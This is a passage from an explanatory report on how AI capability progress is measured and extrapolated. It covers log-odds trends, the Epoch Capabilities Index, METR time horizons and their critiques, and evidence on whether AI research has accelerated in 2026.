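Newer models have since scored higher on AA-Briefcase, which ranks models by an Elo score that combines the share of criteria met with head-to-head comparisons of their work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July. By December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 158 points ahead of it in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, which on an ordinary Elo scale means winning about 71% of comparisons. But an Elo score can't be converted into a share of tasks completed perfectly, so the 3% figure applies only to the models of June 2026.

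The Remote Labor Index shows change more clearly because it reports the same kind of percentage each time. Human judges decide whether a model's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later passed 15.8%. The newer models also had a better harness, so the sixfold rise isn't due to the models alone. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports a higher starting point on its own benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, with a best score of 24.0% in January 2026.

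A success rate also doesn't show whether a model succeeds on the same tasks every time. In a separate test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis gave models five attempts at each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 64% of the time on a single attempt. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, it would have solved 99% of the tasks at least once and 11% on all five attempts. It actually solved 81% at least once and 41% on all five, so it failed every attempt on 19% of the tasks and had mixed results on the other 40%. Someone who can't tell in advance which tasks the model will get right must check every answer, which adds to the reviewing that already slowed the programmers.

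## Trend estimates: what the pace on benchmarks implies about the pace of capability

Percentages are a poor guide to how fast models are improving, because the same gain in ability can move a score by one point or by forty. Researchers therefore often convert scores to log-odds before estimating a rate. For example, if new models gain 3 log-odds a year on a test and one of them scores 5%, models from the next three years would score about 51%, 96% and 99.8%.

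| Months after the 5% score | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | −5.9 | 0.3% |
| 0 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 6 | −1.4 | 19% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 51% |
| 18 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 24 | 3.1 | 96% |

The improvement is perfectly steady, and the score passes 50% after about a year and 95% after about two. But it rose by less than five points in the year before the 5% score and by 46 in the year after it, so anyone who follows the percentages sees a long wait and then a leap. In points, the pace is

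points gained per year = 100 × rate × p × (1 − p)

or 14 points a year at a score of 5% and 75 at a score of 50%.

A rate in log-odds still belongs to one test. Item response theory, a set of methods for comparing people who sat different exams, gives the log-odds of a correct answer as

log-odds = a × (ability − difficulty)

where a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), combined several mathematics tests with this formula. If ability rises by 1 a year, log-odds rise by 1.5 a year on questions with a discrimination of 1.5, and by 3 a year on questions with a discrimination of 3. A test on which log-odds rise twice as fast may simply separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

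### FrontierMath Tier 4 in log-odds

The score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, a gain of 6.65 log-odds in 14 months, or 5.7 a year. A model that scored 48% would be 2.9 log-odds above the first score and 3.8 below the last, so on this scale it would have covered less than half of the distance.

The test is too small to support a figure as exact as 5.7 log-odds a year. With 43 problems, a score of 97.6% means about one failure. A second failure would have lowered the log-odds by 0.7, and a perfect score would have made them infinite. The Wilson intervals are about 2% to 15% for the first score and 88% to 99.6% for the last. Depending on which ends of these intervals are compared, the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 8 log-odds a year.

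Epoch AI's corrections to the problem set affect the last score more than the first. Suppose a fifth of the original problems had wrong official answers. A model that scored 5% would have scored 6.25% on the sound problems, which raises its log-odds by only 0.2. But a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored 80%, a log-odds of 1.4.

The corrected set also has seven fewer problems. If GPT-6 Astra had been tested on seven more and failed them all, its score would have been about 84%, and the rate would have been about 4 a year. Progress on these problems was fast under any of these assumptions, but the rate could easily be off by a third.

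### How the choice of tests steepens the curve

Test makers usually aim just above what current models can do, because a test on which models already score 80% will soon be useless. Developers lose interest once scores approach the maximum. At 3 log-odds a year, scores rise from 10% to 90% in under 18 months. A chart of many such tests shows one steep climb after another even if ability improves steadily, because each test is in use only while its percentage scores rise fastest.

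Some makers also discard questions that a current model gets right, as the makers of ImageNet-A did with photographs. Suppose a maker has 1,000 questions, and today's best model has a 20% chance of solving each of the first 500 and an 80% chance of solving each of the rest. The model tries each question once, and the maker keeps the 500 or so that it fails, about 400 hard ones and 100 easy ones. The model's official score is therefore 0%, but on a second attempt it would score about 32% without having improved.

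The choice of abilities to test may matter even more. The writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark makers need tasks that can be marked mechanically as a success or a failure, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Mechanical marking also makes clear-cut tasks easier for developers to train on.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and which appear suddenly in models above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress look sudden. This happens with office tasks that must meet every criterion to pass.

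When researchers replotted the results with measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. The researchers accepted that some real jumps could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports that several measures changed abruptly at the same point in the training of small models.

Other replies tested the claim directly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice tests. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score:

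Brier score = average over questions of Σ (y − probability given to the option)²

where y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over all the options. A model that rates four options as equally likely gets 0.75, and a perfect one gets 0. All three measures improved only after the model's loss in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. The threshold therefore didn't come from all-or-nothing scoring, though a curve that starts to climb after a flat stretch need not leap.

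*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that had learned addition from different random starting points. The networks' results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. If greater size only makes a network more likely to land in the successful cluster, the average over many networks of each size rises smoothly with size, but a developer who trains only one of each size sees a jump.

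Converting to log-odds doesn't remove every jump either. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four hypothetical models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. In log-odds, the steps are 0.7, 0.8 and 3.6, so the last is more than four times as large as either of the others. A jump that remains under both partial credit and log-odds is worth taking seriously.

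### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models evaluated on more than one of them.

A simplified example shows how, using the formula above with a discrimination of 1 throughout. An old model scores 50% on an easy test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, which is set here to 0. A second model scores 90% on the easy test, so its ability is 2.2. It also scores 20% on a hard test, which must then have a difficulty of 3.6. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 60%, so its ability is 4.0. The first and third models are now on one scale without having taken the same test, but the link between them depends on the second model's scores. If it had scored 95% on the easy test, the third model's ability would be 4.7. In the real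 index, tests have many models in common, which reduces the effect of such errors.

Ho and colleagues found that capability on a scale of this kind rose roughly in a straight line over time. The method uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume this trend. But the unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 15-point gain is three-quarters of the gap between those two models.

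Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and it bases its claim that progress accelerated by 90% on these rates. The later rate is much better supported than the earlier one. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the record rose by only 1.4 points, from 126.2 to 127.6, so most of the gain in the earlier period must have come with GPT-4 or before it. Epoch AI calls its estimates from before 2023 highly uncertain, and the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

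Splitting the models by type gives a similar result. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

A single overall score also doesn't show differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering, so at 15 points a year Astra is over two months behind it in that subject, despite leading it overall.

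Whether such progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale. Princeton CITP notes that chess programs gained Elo points at a nearly constant rate for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. A 100-point Elo lead gives the stronger player an expected score of 64%, wherever the two players are on the scale. Similarly, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. By that rule, a steady gain of 15 points a year means that this task length doubles every four months.

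### METR's time horizon

Task length has the advantage of being measured in time, a unit people understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that marks the result. METR timed professionals on the tasks, usually about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure instead. It then ran each model several times per task and fitted the curve

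log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time in minutes)

A model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has log-odds of zero when log₂ of the time in minutes is 6, so its 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. For 80% success, the log-odds must be 1.39, which gives a horizon of 13 minutes.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simpler rule in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The success rate then halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. Under this rule, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore of little use to someone who needs near-certainty.

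METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The result depends heavily on the starting year, as these doubling times from METR (2026) show. The last column is a simple extrapolation from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, roughly a month's work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
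|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The trend over the shortest period describes recent models best but is based on the fewest models. Each model's time horizon is also imprecise. METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling, and they grow as fewer tasks remain that models fail.

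METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, follows METR in leaving models with such estimates out of the fitted line. This keeps out bad measurements, but the line then can't show a speed-up or slowdown among the newest models. The projection's uncertainty bands account for the choice of models but not the choice of tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger.

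Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take a few minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curve also predicted success better on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

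The trend in METR's chart holds despite this. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that does not use minutes, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's original horizons. The chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Nobody knows whether the relation stays close to a straight line for tasks that take weeks or months, as extrapolations to such tasks assume.

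### Horizons outside software

METR applied the same idea to other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed widely in length. In a preliminary version of the comparison, models' horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 100 times shorter than those for science questions, mathematics contests or software. If a horizon doubles every four months, it takes more than two years to grow 100-fold.

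Time horizons work badly as a measure in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that the time a task takes humans hardly predicted whether models succeeded on METR's video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant work. If a ten-minute task is no harder for a model than a one-minute task, a tenfold longer horizon is little evidence of greater ability.

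Even in software, METR warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as a day of an employee's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the models to people with little context, such as new hires or outside contractors, and someone who knows the project may need far less time for the same task.

METR broadened its tests in November 2026 with the longer, more open-ended tasks presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models remained weaker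 at judgement than at coding. These results show that models perform poorly on such tasks, but not yet how fast they are improving.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's best evidence for an acceleration in 2024 comes from testing how well fitted curves predicted later data. It tested eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning exercises. It fitted each curve to the early data only, checked the predictions over the next six months, then added another model to the data and repeated the process.

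On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The conclusion held however the researchers chose which models to include, although several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have had little reason to train for these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three independent measures.

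METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) argues that there has been a second, more recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as before. On the company's own version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

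The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR itself warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers easily verified tasks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

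Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table uses only the first and last record in each period. The last row includes Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November.

| Period | Best Claude model, points per year | Best model from any company, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 to October 2025 | 13 | 15 |
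| October 2025 to early September 2026 | 18 | 17 |
| October 2025 to early November 2026 | 24 | 22 |

With Fable 5.2 included, Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold and the overall pace about 1.5-fold, close to METR's two figures. Without that model, the increases are 1.4-fold and 1.2-fold, so the public case for a recent acceleration depends heavily on it. Epoch AI's scores also change between editions, and Epoch AI has moved the index to a new statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the change.

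Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The table partly supports this. In October 2025 the best Claude model was about 3 points behind the record. If it had been level with the record, Anthropic's figures would look like those in the right-hand column, and about half of its extra speed would disappear.

Naam's stronger objection is that agents' horizons on real work are much shorter than the ECI implies. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their agents complete internal research tasks of various lengths. From these data, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

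Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the right field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three to four times. A constant gap would not slow the trend, so Naam's case also depends on the claim that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmarks imply.

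Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough test. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, that is 1.8 and 2.2 a year, slower than in the example at the start. Drawing METR's kind of line through the two groups of tasks in each month, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

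| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, OpenAI's agents were doubling their horizon every five months, fairly close to the benchmark trend. At 80%, doubling would take about a year and a half. On this reading, the agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend a line through two points to tasks far shorter than those in either group. As the agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some progress. Still, Naam and METR can both be largely right about the pace, since they emphasise different success rates and different kinds of task.

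Success rates also vary with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore shift the overall rate even if the agents stayed the same.

### Forecasts and outcomes

A later model has already allowed a fair test of METR's trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Their main trend, a doubling every seven months, implied a horizon of about 6 hours a year later. They also thought the horizon might have been doubling every four months since 2024, which implied about 15 hours. In spring 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The faster trend was closer, although METR had changed its set of tasks in the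 meantime and this estimate is at the limit of what the new set can measure.

The ECI has also run ahead of its trend. Extending 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 gives about 168 for early November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174 then, roughly five months ahead of the trend. The same line had fitted well until summer 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that June, against a predicted 161.7.

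Some forecasters underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. If AI caused 80% of the measured acceleration, it contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But METR's analyses produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which include Greenblatt's range, so his forecast may have been less wrong than it looks.

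How accurate the *AI 2027* scenario, which the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, looks so far depends on the comparison. Mowshowitz takes METR's twofold acceleration to mean that AI research is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. According to Naam, the scenario has agents completing months-long software tasks by late 2026, and those tasks are more than 100 times as long as the research tasks that OpenAI's and Google's agents complete reliably. The AI Futures Project's leaders had warned that time horizons might be much longer on benchmarks than in real work.
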